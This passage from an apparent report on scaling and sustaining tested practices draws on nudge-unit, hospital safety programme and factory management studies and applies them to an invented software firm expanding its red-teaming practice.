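Organisations usually expand the practice that did best in early tests, and the best result is often partly luck. Suppose a firm pilots five safety practices, each of which would reveal 3 additional flaws per release on average. By chance, the pilot results are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The firm expands the practice that scored 5, which then reveals 3. The retained effect is 60%, even though the practice hasn't changed. Similar selection may be one reason health programmes lost so much of their effect even without an obvious bias, since researchers have more reason to seek money for a larger trial after a promising pilot. A firm that has tried only red teaming can make a similar mistake by quoting its best pilot team's result.

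Using volunteer sites can have the same effect. Opower's energy reports retained about 74% of their early effect at later sites. The paired health studies offer little evidence about volunteering, perhaps because people volunteer for the larger trial too. Kraft and colleagues suspect that tutoring programmes start with the pupils who have most to gain and then expand to others who benefit less. If the three pilot teams in the invented firm volunteered because their products were risky, red teaming would find fewer flaws elsewhere even if the specialists did equally good work.

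The evidence on expert delivery is stronger. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020) studied 39 pairs of pilots and larger trials on childhood obesity in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases in pilot versus efficacy/effectiveness*. In 19 pairs, experts delivered the pilot and less experienced people delivered the larger trial. The standardised mean difference fell by an average of 0.33 between the two trials in these pairs, compared with 0.02 where experts delivered both. In one of the paper's examples, specially trained educators taught a preschool programme in the first trial, and ordinary classroom teachers taught it in a later trial that had less effect.

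Expertise matters less for some practices than for others. Nudge-unit trials involving university academics did no better than the rest, perhaps because a reminder email works the same way no matter who helped write it. Red teaming is more like teaching, because its results depend on what the tester notices and decides to try next. The invented firm should therefore expect a larger drop in results if it replaces its two specialists with engineers who have taken a short course.

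A pilot site may also get help that later sites will not. In an American school exercise programme that Beets and colleagues cite, consultants made 3,089 visits over two and a half years, about 55 per school, to advise teachers and demonstrate lessons. The version that spread later had no such visits. Across the obesity trials, effects fell by an average of 0.35 where the larger trial dropped the pilot's extra support and by 0.13 where it kept that support, though only four pairs of trials were in the second group.

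In a red-teaming pilot, specialists might work with engineers to reproduce each flaw, and the executive sponsor might postpone other work so the team can fix it. The thirtieth team to adopt red teaming might receive only a written report. Its testers could find just as many flaws while its engineers fixed far fewer. A firm that counted only the flaws found would miss this loss.

Finally, people may receive less of the practice itself. Support helps people carry out a practice, but the budget determines how much of it they can provide. One children's programme in the obesity research went from 19 lessons over 10 months to 6 lessons over 7 weeks. In *Economic evaluation of a multi-strategy intervention that improves school-based physical activity policy*, Lane, Nathan and colleagues (2022) analysed a school exercise trial in which training a teacher or two from each school to lead the programme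 took up more than half of the health service's costs. Organisers looking for savings naturally start with the most expensive part, but this training may also be what makes the programme work.

Automation can reduce the need for such cuts. *Sustainability, spread, and scale in trials using audit and feedback* reviews trials that gave health workers data on their own performance. Some trial teams reported that they could extend automated feedback across a health system much more cheaply than methods that relied on training and site visits. If the invented firm hires 10 specialists instead of the 40 it needs, each release gets a quarter of the testing time unless software takes over some of the work.

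### What this would mean for the invented firm

The firm's pilot teams found 6 additional serious flaws per release after they adopted red teaming. If other teams got 33% to 49% of that gain, they would find about 2 to 3 additional serious flaws per release.

This would increase the staff time needed to find each additional flaw. Red teaming a release takes four weeks of staff time, or about 0.7 weeks per additional flaw in the pilot. With a gain of 2 to 3 flaws, it would be between 1.3 and 2 weeks. Red teaming could still be worthwhile, since a single flaw that lets strangers approve their own refunds might cost far more than two weeks' pay. But an executive who had expected 6 additional flaws per release would be disappointed, and might cancel a practice that was worth keeping.

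The calculation is only an illustration, because none of the paired trials involved software and counts of flaws behave differently from health outcomes. Testers cannot find eight serious flaws in a product that contains three. A first round of red teaming may also uncover faults that have been in a product for years. Later rounds will find fewer once engineers have fixed these, which is a sign of success rather than of a weakening practice.

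The 33% to 49% range may not suit this firm, because it comes from pairs without a given bias, while the firm's pilot relied on volunteers and specialists. If the firm used less skilled testers at larger scale, a closer match would be the range for biases that the larger trial removed, which is −24% to 70%, or from about 1 flaw fewer per release to 4 more. If the firm kept the same level of expertise and support, the range for biases that the larger trial kept, 26% to 104%, would give a gain of about 2 to 6. These ranges are too wide to predict how many flaws a manager should expect, but they are a good reason not to plan on a gain of 6.

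The firm could get a better figure by testing the version of red teaming it can afford. *Consolidated guidance for behavioral intervention pilot and feasibility studies* recommends that a pilot resemble the later trial in support, staff, participants, length and measures. The firm might choose 16 of the remaining 37 teams at random, give 8 newly trained testers for one week per release, and let the other 8 carry on as before. Both groups would need the same definition of a serious flaw, and someone would have to record the flaws customers reported after release to show what the testers had missed. With only eight teams in each group, the estimate would still be imprecise, but it would apply to the firm's own products and the testers it could hire.

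## Follow-ups of which tested practices organisations keep

A practice can work in a pilot and again in a larger trial, then disappear because nobody continues it. Researchers seldom check whether this has happened. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) did so in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* for one of the two American nudge units, the one that worked mainly with cities.

### The American city trials

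That unit was the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that uses behavioural research to improve government services. Between 2015 and 2019 it helped 67 departments in 30 US cities run 73 randomised trials. In one, a city sent some people its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines and others a simpler version, and compared how many in each group paid within three months.

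These changes should have been easy to adopt. They were cheap, and each city had evidence from its own residents. Departments had dealt with legal and political objections before each trial began. The staff who helped run a trial were usually the ones who would continue using the new message, and the unit gave them a short report and presented the results.

The researchers began contacting the departments in March 2021. Over a year, with an average of four exchanges per department, they got an answer for all 73 trials. They counted a nudge as adopted if the department had used it in its messages at any time after the trial, even if it had since stopped. If a nudge had several parts, using half of them counted as adoption. By this generous definition, cities adopted the nudges from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The share still in use when the researchers made contact, two to six years after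 the trials, may have been lower.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. Cities adopted 25% of the nudges that had no effect or a negative one, 25% of those with a positive effect that could have been due to chance, and 30% of those with a statistically significant benefit. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest, but this difference could also have been due to chance. Forgetfulness does not seem to explain the pattern, since 14 of the 15 contacts who recalled their trial's result had it right.

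What mattered far more was whether the department had already been sending the message before the trial. In 21 trials the department changed the wording of an existing letter, email or text. In the other 52 it sent something new. The counts by result in this table follow from the paper's percentages:

| Type of message | Adopted after a significant benefit | Adopted after any other result | Adopted overall |
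|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| New | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 (12%) |

Departments that tested a change to a message they already sent nearly always kept the change if it had clearly worked, although 21 trials are too few to measure this precisely. Departments that created a new message for the trial dropped 22 of the 23 that had clearly worked. The overall rates of 25% and 30% don't show this difference because most of the trials involved new messages.

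### Four explanations

The gap between existing and new messages was 55 percentage points, or 60 points after DellaVigna and colleagues controlled for effect size, type of nudge, policy area and differences between cities. They consider four possible reasons for the gap.

The first is cost, since a department's budget already covers the letters it sends every year, while a new letter needs new money. But the gap was nearly the same for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send.

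Another possible explanation is that departments with existing messages are better staffed and organised. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, so differences between cities cannot explain it. But departments within a city also differ, so as a rough check the researchers looked at how many forms each department put online and how often it updated them. The departments in the trials resembled their counterparts in similar cities nearby. Those with existing messages posted more forms than the others, though, so the check does not completely rule out this explanation.

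The third possibility is an unrecorded difference, such as officials having more faith in messages they already sent. The researchers think the opposite is more likely, because a new message takes more work to set up and officials were unlikely to agree to that work unless they had high hopes for it. But departments were not randomly assigned to change an old message or create a new one. Some new messages, such as an invitation to a particular public meeting, may also have had no second use.

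The researchers favour the fourth explanation, organisational inertia, the tendency to continue existing routines and let new ones lapse. If a department already sends a letter every year, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little effort. If the letter began with the trial, that job may end with the trial too.

Two further findings fit this account. When cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing rather than a version without the nudge. This is only modest support, because some of the trials had no such version. When a city did adopt a nudge from a trial of several versions, it chose the most effective one in five cases out of six, so evidence apparently influenced what cities wrote once they had decided to send a message.

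### What staff and forecasters expected

To find out what might prevent this inertia, the researchers surveyed 17 city employees about 25 trials in which a nudge had shown promise but the city had not adopted it. They also surveyed 45 officials who had not taken part in the trials. Both groups rated seven kinds of help and put priority from decision-makers first. Logistical support, training, extra staff time and funding came next, and reminders and stronger evidence came last. One respondent described evaluation as an "extra" on top of regular jobs and said people dropped it unless their manager expected it. These ratings are opinions, and the researchers did not test whether any of the seven would have worked.

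Cities adopted 33% of nudges where at least one of the original staff still worked in the department, compared with 19% where they had all left. The difference could have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers compared trials within the same city and allowed for other features of the trials. It therefore doesn't establish that a practice needs its original champion.

Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 118 people, mostly academics, to predict them. The average guess for overall adoption was 32%, close to the actual 27%. The forecasters were much less accurate about what drove adoption, expecting a gap of 11 points between existing and new messages, a fifth of the real one. Government workers did better but guessed only 22 points. When asked why cities might not adopt a nudge, about a third of the forecasters mentioned something like inertia, but their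 predicted gap was no larger than that of the others.

Some cities learned from a trial without keeping the message it had tested. One department stopped texting people about court hearings but used similar wording in texts about citations. Other cities went on to run trials of their own. Cities reported wider uses of this kind after 22% of the trials, and a follow-up that covers only the original practice will miss them. These uses were more common after strong results, but whether the original message had been new made no difference.

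### Adoption rates elsewhere in the public sector

DellaVigna and colleagues compare their 27% with rates from other studies, including three of public programmes:

| Programme | What counted as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges in 30 US cities | The department used the nudge at some time after the trial | 27% |
| Tax reminders in 1,465 Brazilian municipalities | The municipality was sending a reminder one to two years after its mayor attended a conference | 36% |
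| 633 Chinese policy experiments | The central government extended the policy to the whole country | 54% |
| 41 innovations funded by USAID, then the American foreign aid agency | The innovation reached more than a million people | 24% |

These definitions differ too much for the figures to be combined into a general adoption rate. In Brazil, researchers invited a random group of mayors to a session about reminder letters, but did not ask which municipalities already sent them. The 36% therefore includes some that were already sending the letters. The Chinese figure records central government decisions to make a policy national, which do not show that every locality used the policy or kept it. The USAID threshold is based on the number of users, so an innovation that 900,000 people used for a decade would not have met it.

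Existing routines also seem to have helped in two of these programmes, though the evidence is less clear. USAID-funded innovations that used existing distribution networks were three times as likely to reach wide use as those that had to build their own, though they may also have been cheaper. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data, the session seemed to have more effect on municipalities that already sent letters, but that estimate is imprecise and a different model fits the data about as well.

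Hospitals and clinics run by the US Veterans Health Administration kept practices at a higher rate. Under one of its programmes, staff propose practices that have worked at their own site, and directors of other facilities bid for them by offering staff time and other resources. The winning facilities then get up to a year of outside help. Jackson, Fix and colleagues (2024) report in *Diffusion of excellence* that 56% of the facilities that first copied a practice in this way had kept it, in some cases for up to six years. These directors had made the practice a priority before it arrived, which is what the city staff said they needed. But the programme had chosen 88 practices from 3,280 applications, and the directors who took part were keen enough to bid, so it is unclear how much their support contributed.

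Early success is also an unreliable guide to whether a practice lasts. *Implementation and sustainment of diverse practices in a large integrated health system*, a 2020 study, followed up teams about a year and a half after they had tried to introduce a new practice. Of the 17 teams that had succeeded at first, 12 reported still using it, as did 7 of the 13 that had initially failed. Researchers had asked teams at six months whether their practice would last, and 18 of 27 predicted correctly.

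### The Ontario figure

A more pessimistic estimate often appears in writing about health care. *Implementing and Sustaining Changes* (2013), a guide from the Canadian provincial agency Health Quality Ontario, estimates that fewer than 40% of improvement initiatives reach sustained use in more than one area of an organisation. *The unpredictable journeys of spreading, sustaining and scaling healthcare innovations* (Côté-Boileau, Denis and colleagues, 2019) quotes the same statement from a companion guide.

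The 2013 guide introduces the figure with "It is estimated" and gives no sample or follow-up period. Its only reference is a 2001 article by Counte and Meurer on the problems of assessing quality improvement programmes. An earlier American paper by Woodward Hagg, Workman-Germann and colleagues, *Implementation of Systems Redesign*, cites the same article for almost the same sentence, but omits the condition about spreading to more than one area. That condition ought to lower the percentage, since some initiatives last without spreading, yet both give the same figure. Alberta Health Services' *Scaling-up and Spreading Innovations in Healthcare* (2019) also cites the article, but for the claim that most initiatives fail to reach sustained use.

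These documents all trace back to a single article, so they don't independently support one another. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate of unknown accuracy, not as a measured rate comparable to the 27% from the American cities.

Woodward Hagg and colleagues also give figures for 36 projects that they helped hospitals in Indiana complete. Of these, 25 met most of their goals for more than six months. The researchers report a rate of 78%, but this leaves out four projects that the hospitals never put into use, and including them lowers the rate to 69%. Six months is also a short time, and the researchers were judging their own programme.

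### Adding a safety test to an existing routine

Many software companies have a release gate, a set of checks that a product must pass before it goes to customers. Suppose the invented firm already runs automated tests on every monthly release, and a manager signs off on each release that passes. If the firm adds a safety evaluation to those tests, the evaluation will run every month unless someone removes it. A separate monthly safety meeting with its own report would need someone to call the meeting and write the report each time. Once the executive who sponsored the pilot moves on, people can let the meeting lapse without deciding to abolish it.

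The city trials suggest that the added test would be more likely to survive than the meeting, even if the meeting had found more problems during the pilot. DellaVigna and colleagues suspect that companies face similar inertia after their own experiments, but they lacked the comprehensive company data to check. The firm could find out by randomly assigning half of its remaining teams to run a safety evaluation through the release gate and the other half to run the same evaluation through a new meeting, then seeing which teams still did it a year later. The city study had no such random assignment.

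The red-teaming pilot was more like a new message than a reworded one. Specialists came for two weeks to do a job that nobody in the team had done before, and the team had no routine for bringing them back. The firm can still add parts of the work to the gate. Engineers can turn many of the flaws the specialists find into automated tests for later releases. The form the manager already signs can include the date of the latest red teaming and any serious flaws that remain.

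Looking for new flaws will still take specialists' time every month. The survey of city staff is more relevant here, because a senior manager would have to fund the specialists and expect team leads to work with them. Before the pilot starts, the firm could name who will do the red teaming in the first month after the pilot ends and which budget will pay for it. If nobody can name them, a good pilot result is unlikely to be enough to keep the red teaming going.

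The comparison with the city trials is limited because a nudge is a change of wording, so once a clerk has edited the template, every letter contains the whole nudge. Adding a line to a release form does not ensure that teams do the red teaming properly. A team could fill it in after a two-hour session and still count as a success in a follow-up that checked only whether teams were still red teaming. The firm would also need to record how many days the specialists spent and what they found.

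Cost and staffing may also matter more for red teaming than they did for the cities. If the firm stopped red teaming after the pilot, that might be because it couldn't hire the 40 specialists it needed.

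## Hospital safety programmes that spread and ones that did not

As with red teaming, a hospital can officially adopt a safety practice while staff carry it out badly. Researchers have followed two hospital practices that succeeded early and were then tried much more widely. One is a set of precautions against catheter infections, which intensive care units in Michigan adopted and English units later copied. The other is a checklist that surgical teams go through together at set points in an operation.

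### Michigan

A central venous catheter is a narrow tube that runs into a large vein and ends near the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids, but bacteria can follow it into the blood. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate of 80,000 such infections a year in American intensive care units, with up to 28,000 deaths.

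The Michigan programme grew out of a pilot at one hospital. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore had cut the infection rate there from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero, as Chopra and Shojania recount in *Recipes for checklists and bundles* (2012). A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day.

In October 2003 the Johns Hopkins team and Michigan's hospital association invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit to join the programme. They asked doctors to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin if possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Staff used a checklist during each insertion and stopped doctors who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Each unit kept the supplies together on a cart and received regular reports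 of its infection rate. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, supported by phone coaching and a statewide meeting twice a year.

Of the 108 Michigan units that joined, 103 supplied usable data. Their average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 within 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units were reporting no infections. The estimated overall reduction was 66% after adjusting for hospital size and teaching status. The average rate fell by 6.3 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, which was 56% of the drop in the Baltimore pilot, but the Michigan units had less room to improve because they started from a lower rate.

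This was a before-and-after study, so it could not separate the programme's effects from those of anything else that happened at the time. Pronovost and colleagues had no data from units outside the programme. They could not assign units at random, because every unit wanted to take part and choose its own start date. Forty units started so quickly that they had no earlier rate for comparison, and eight more did not report one. The researchers also lacked the resources to watch doctors insert catheters, so they did not know how often doctors followed the precautions.

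Later research makes it more likely that the Michigan programme had a real effect. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis that compared 95 hospitals in the programme with 364 in the surrounding region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Michigan group, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomised trial elsewhere, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend.

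### England

In 2009 the National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, began a two-year programme called Matching Michigan. About 96% of England's intensive care units took part. They joined in four successive groups, so evaluators could compare participating units with those still waiting, a comparison the original Michigan programme had lacked. If the programme itself reduced infections, the rate should have stayed high in the waiting units and dropped once they joined.

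The average rate in the programme's adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.48, close to Michigan's 1.4, but the units waiting to join had apparently been improving just as fast. Units joined in groups, and each later group entered with a rate close to the one the previous group had already reached. The starting figure of 3.7 came from the first group alone, which had only 15 adult units, all in the north-east of England.

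The programme did not target infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care, but these also fell at about the same pace. The decline did not speed up after units received training in the precautions. Units that attended both training days supplied more complete data than the others but did not have lower infection rates.

The invented firm could easily misread a similar result. Suppose customers report five serious flaws per release before a group of teams adopts red teaming, and two a year later. The firm would have little reason to credit red teaming for this 60% drop if reports also fell from five to two among the teams still waiting, perhaps because every team had switched to a safer underlying model.

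The English units waiting to join the programme were an imperfect comparison, because they could read about the precautions on a public website from the start. Some may also have tried harder knowing their turn was coming. Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may therefore have underestimated the programme's effect. Even so, the evaluation shows that infections did not stay high until the programme arrived.

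### How the programmes differed

The English organisers copied most of Michigan's components, but they ran the programme differently and introduced it to hospitals that had already done much of the work it involved.

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | A university team and the state hospital association | A government agency, with senior clinicians as advisers |
| Contact between units | Weekly calls at first, then monthly, and a workshop every six months | Two training days, with online sessions that few people attended |
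| The precautions | New to many units as a single checklist | Health department policy since 2007 |
| Average infection rate at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Average infection rate at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Comparison with units not taking part | None in the original study | Units that were waiting to join |

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) emphasises the influence that clinicians in the Michigan programme had on one another. Forty units signed up after an invitation appeared in the hospital association's newsletter. Others asked to join as word spread, until staying out would have looked odd. The leaders included intensive care clinicians whom staff saw as insiders. Up to 500 people attended the workshops, where unit teams increasingly ran the sessions and described how they had dealt with reluctant colleagues. The organisers also told the story of Josie King,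 an 18-month-old girl who died after a series of hospital errors that began with a catheter infection. Staff who had regarded infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care came to see them as preventable.

The leaders also applied pressure. If a unit failed to send its data, they contacted the hospital's chief executive, and if that failed, they asked the unit to withdraw. No unit withdrew. They told nurses to phone them if a doctor insisted on ignoring the precautions. No nurse called, but some changed a doctor's mind by threatening to. But the leaders let each unit design its own checklist as long as it kept the main principles, much as Hawe proposed when she distinguished a component's function from its form.

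The evidence for England is better because Dixon-Woods and colleagues observed the programme while it was running. They spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 staff there. Among the participating units, staff in one said the programme had transformed their care, staff in five said it had reinforced improvements already under way, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit.

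Many of these staff saw the programme as another government order, although hospital chief executives had formally agreed to join. They had found earlier infection campaigns harsh, and some feared officials would use their figures to shame them. They also thought they had already solved the problem. One senior doctor said wearing a hat was basically the only new requirement. In another unit, someone had crossed out the programme's name on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Staff from different units did not meet again after the training days, so they had little chance to learn from one another or compare their standards.

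The unit that changed most had discovered that its infection rate was much higher than its staff had realised. A young senior doctor brought doctors and nurses together to lead the work. Senior nurses watched catheter insertions and interrupted when they saw a mistake, even if a senior doctor was inserting the catheter. The unit's reported infection rate fell to zero.

### Testing the explanations

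Resentment and fatigue can explain why English staff gave the programme so little credit, but infections still fell by a similar proportion to Michigan's. The two units the researchers visited outside the programme were also using the precautions. If the English figures are right, units could reach a low infection rate without belonging to a network of enthusiastic peers.

A general downward trend fits the infection data better. English hospitals had faced years of policies, campaigns and new research on infections, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues think each of these added to the pressure to improve. Michigan's success was part of that pressure. On this view, the programme arrived late, when the pressure was already reducing infections, and it had most to offer units that earlier efforts had missed.

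Chopra and Shojania suggest that the main cause of the downward trend in infections could be technical. They cite research in which chlorhexidine and full sterile drapes, by themselves, reduced infections about as much as the whole Michigan programme. Once a hospital stocks only chlorhexidine, doctors will use it whether or not teamwork improves. Only 13 of Michigan's 67 hospitals had chlorhexidine in their catheter kits when the programme began. Six weeks after the organisers wrote to the chief executives, 46 had it in their intensive care units. New supplies may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of culture change in Michigan. Many English hospitals had made the same change of supplies before their programme started.

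Chopra and Shojania also consider it plausible that infections fell less than reported. Hospitals confirm these infections by testing blood, and doctors who believe they have prevented infections may order fewer tests. In 17 English units that the programme's evaluators checked, blood tests ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. Outside reviewers agreed with the units' verdicts for 94% of the patients whose positive tests they examined, but could not identify infections in untested patients. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, a new programme to set up standard national surveillance began in 2011.

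Infections could really have fallen if hospitals were still switching to chlorhexidine during the programme. If most had already switched, a further 60% fall is harder to believe, and a change in testing becomes a more likely explanation. Neither explanation can be ruled out without a record of which units switched and when.

Flaw counts from red teaming have the same weakness, because a team that tests for two days will usually find fewer flaws than one that tests for two weeks, even if its product is worse. This is another reason for the firm to record testing time and the flaws that customers report.

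### Explaining a success after the fact

Another weakness of the Michigan account is that two of its five authors, Christine Goeschel and Peter Pronovost, had helped lead the programme, and nobody had done fieldwork in the units while it ran. The group worked from the original plan, the leaders' recollections and general social theory, and everyone involved knew that infections had fallen.

Once a programme is known to have succeeded, it is easy to find a reason for its success in almost any feature. The Michigan workshops had a cocktail hour, and participants received T-shirts listing all the hospitals taking part. Dixon-Woods and colleagues count these among the ways the organisers built a community. If infections had not fallen, a critic could have cited them as signs that the organisers were neglecting the medicine.

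Dixon-Woods and colleagues say that a reconstruction of this kind is no substitute for fieldwork during a programme. Still, they argue that if units joined because their peers were joining, a few showcase sites may have trouble attracting followers, and organisers may do better to recruit many sites at once. This is a good reason to doubt that the invented firm's other 37 team leads would follow one admired team, though it depends on an untested explanation of why units joined.

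The English fieldwork avoids some of these problems but has others. The researchers grouped units by how much credit staff gave the programme, and did not audit practice or verify infection rates in each unit. If the programme improved a unit without its staff noticing, that unit would have counted among the 11 with little change. Some units could also have changed after the visits. One of the four researchers had been the programme's senior clinical adviser.

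Interviews are good evidence of what staff thought and of obstacles that an infection rate does not show. They cannot establish how many infections would have occurred without the programme, because the staff did not know. As with absorptive capacity, the firm could test whether peer leadership matters, but only if it recorded beforehand which teams have a respected engineer who favours red teaming.

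### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. Before the first cut, for example, team members pause to introduce themselves, confirm the site of the operation, review the critical steps and check that the patient has received antibiotics in time.

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported large improvements after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. The World Health Organization estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and the English health service began a national programme within weeks of the study's publication. But this was a before-and-after study, and staff knew that researchers were interested in the results.

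A much larger test took place in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, asked every surgical hospital when it had introduced one. They then used health records to compare operations in a three-month period ending three months before that date with operations in a three-month period starting three months after it. The comparison covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations.

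| Study | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| 101 hospitals in Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Both changes in Ontario could have been due to chance. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of dying to a 3% increase. The study was large enough to show that Ontario was very unlikely to have had an effect like the one in the eight hospitals, where deaths fell by almost half.

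Part of the difference in death rates reflects the kinds of surgery involved. About 60% of the Ontario patients had operations that did not require a hospital stay, and about a fifth had eye surgery, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But the checklist had no clear effect on riskier operations either. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate was 1.71% before hospitals adopted the checklist and 1.58% afterwards, a difference that could have been due to chance.

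Urbach and colleagues had no comparison group, so other changes in Ontario could have hidden a benefit. They think this is unlikely, because surgical results tend to improve over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective. Their records were less reliable for complications than for deaths.

### Completed forms and real use

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health disputed such figures in an editorial published with the study, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. A nurse can tick every box even if the surgeon has not stopped to listen. Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use of the checklist may explain their result. The ministry had not required formal team training, and hospitals introduced the checklist in different ways.

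Some checklist items depend more than others on how staff carry them out. Chopra and Shojania point out that antibiotics given at the right time reduce infections no matter how well the team communicates, but a pause to discuss the operation achieves nothing if people treat it as a box to tick. Red teaming is more like the discussion, because it depends on what testers notice.

Urbach and colleagues also describe a hospital in the Netherlands that made the checklist mandatory. Staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. The odds of death were much lower than before among patients whose checklist was complete, but no lower among those whose checklist was partly complete or blank. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of completing the checklist, because staff are more likely to skip a form in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger. Urbach and colleagues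 think such differences between patients probably explain much of the higher risk where staff had not used the checklist.

Observers of the catheter programme in England found that only 8 of the 17 units understood that staff were supposed to use the checklist during an insertion, not fill it in afterwards as a record. Only two units always used it as intended. A senior nurse in one unit said executives sent emails asking why staff had not submitted their data. She said staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted the catheters.

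Poor use is a likely explanation, but there is no direct evidence for it because no one made comparable observations across Ontario. Supporters could also use this explanation to excuse any bad result. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that deaths and complications fell in the eight hospitals even though teams did not complete every item, so the original success does not show that perfect use is necessary. Urbach and colleagues offer other reasons why the early results may have been too good. Staff may work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and hospitals whose results improve are more likely to publish them.

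The invented firm could report that all 40 teams had red teamed every release and still know as little about the quality of the work as Ontario's ministry did. To find out more, it could send an experienced tester to observe a random sample of sessions. It could also ask a second group to test some of the same releases without seeing the first group's findings. If the second group kept finding serious flaws that the first had missed, the firm could not take a 100% completion rate as evidence that the testing was thorough.

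### Mandates and volunteers

Ontario's reporting requirement got checklists into hospitals quickly. All 101 hospitals were using one by September 2010, and 37 of them had started that April, shortly before public reporting began. A firm that wants every team to start by a certain date has reason to consider a mandate.

Urbach and colleagues found that hospitals that adopted the practice early did no better than those that adopted it late. They compared the two groups to check whether a practice works less well when people who do not believe in it are made to use it, and assumed that early adopters were more enthusiastic. But the adoption date is only a rough guide to enthusiasm, because some early hospitals may have been preparing for the requirement.

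South Carolina's programme was voluntary, and hospitals that joined received help adapting the checklist and training their surgical teams. In 2017 Haynes and colleagues reported that 14 hospitals had completed it. The death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery at those hospitals fell from about 3.4% in 2010 to 2.8% in 2013, while at 44 other hospitals in the state it rose from 3.5% to 3.7%. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began.

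This comparison is stronger than a simple before-and-after study, but the 14 hospitals chose to join and finished the programme, so their managers might have improved surgery anyway. They also received more help than Ontario required its hospitals to provide, so the training, rather than voluntary participation, could have made the difference. The catheter programmes have the same problem. Michigan's units volunteered, but they also had more contact with one another, more infections to prevent and leaders willing to phone a chief executive.

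Authority and local leadership can support each other. In the five English units where the programme reinforced existing work, local leaders used its national status to ask for resources and to tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory. In units where senior doctors were unconvinced, that status made the programme easier to dismiss as bureaucracy.

None of these studies gave hospitals the same training and then randomly assigned some to adopt a practice by requirement and others by invitation. The firm could come closer to such a test by training all 37 remaining teams in the same way and making red teaming compulsory for a randomly chosen half and optional for the rest. It would then have to compare all the teams in each half, including those that declined, because comparing only the teams that took part would favour the volunteers.

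## Experiments and rollout data from companies

Companies extend only some of their profitable practices from one site to the others, even though their owners usually have the authority to extend them all. Some of the best evidence comes from a randomised trial in Indian textile factories, because the researchers went back years later to see which practices had lasted.

### Textile plants near Mumbai

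*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that began in 2008 and involved 28 plants in 17 family-owned firms, which wove cotton cloth and had about 270 employees on average. The researchers scored the plants on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as servicing machines before they break down and keeping track of old stock. Many plants collected information without using it. Of the plants that later received the most help, 93% recorded faults in their cloth, but only 29% checked the records daily or by type of fault.

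Consultants spent a month assessing each plant in the experiment and recommended changes. In a randomly chosen group of firms, they stayed for another four months to help carry out the changes. Many directors were sceptical, so the consultants often started with easy changes in one part of the factory and moved on to harder ones once the first had shown results. By August 2010 the share of practices in use had risen by 38 percentage points at these treatment plants and by 12 points at the control plants, which had received only the assessment and advice. Output rose by 9.4% in the treatment firms relative to the control firms, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at about $325,000 per plant a year.

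Some treatment firms had other plants, five in all, where the consultants did not work. Use of the practices rose by 17.5 points at these plants, nearly half the rise at the treatment plants, because executives copied what they had seen succeed. The directors all belonged to the family that controlled the firm, so they stood to gain from any improvement. Few practices spread from one firm in the study to another.

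The researchers went back in 2017 and scored the plants again:

| Plants | Practices in use before the trial | In 2011 | In 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Other plants in the treatment firms | about 30% | 47% | 47% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their gains by 2011 (14 of 35 points). In the version published in 2020, Bloom and colleagues put the loss at about half of the practices adopted, probably because the 40% figure is net of a few practices that the plants took up later. The control plants lost two-thirds of their smaller gain. The plants that had copied the practices dropped some but went on adopting others, and by 2017 they had caught up with the plants where the consultants had worked. An owner who checked only the pilot sites would have seen a steady decline and missed the progress at the plants that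 copied them.

More of the practices survived than the researchers and consultants had predicted before the visit. Their average predictions of the scores were too low for every group of plants.

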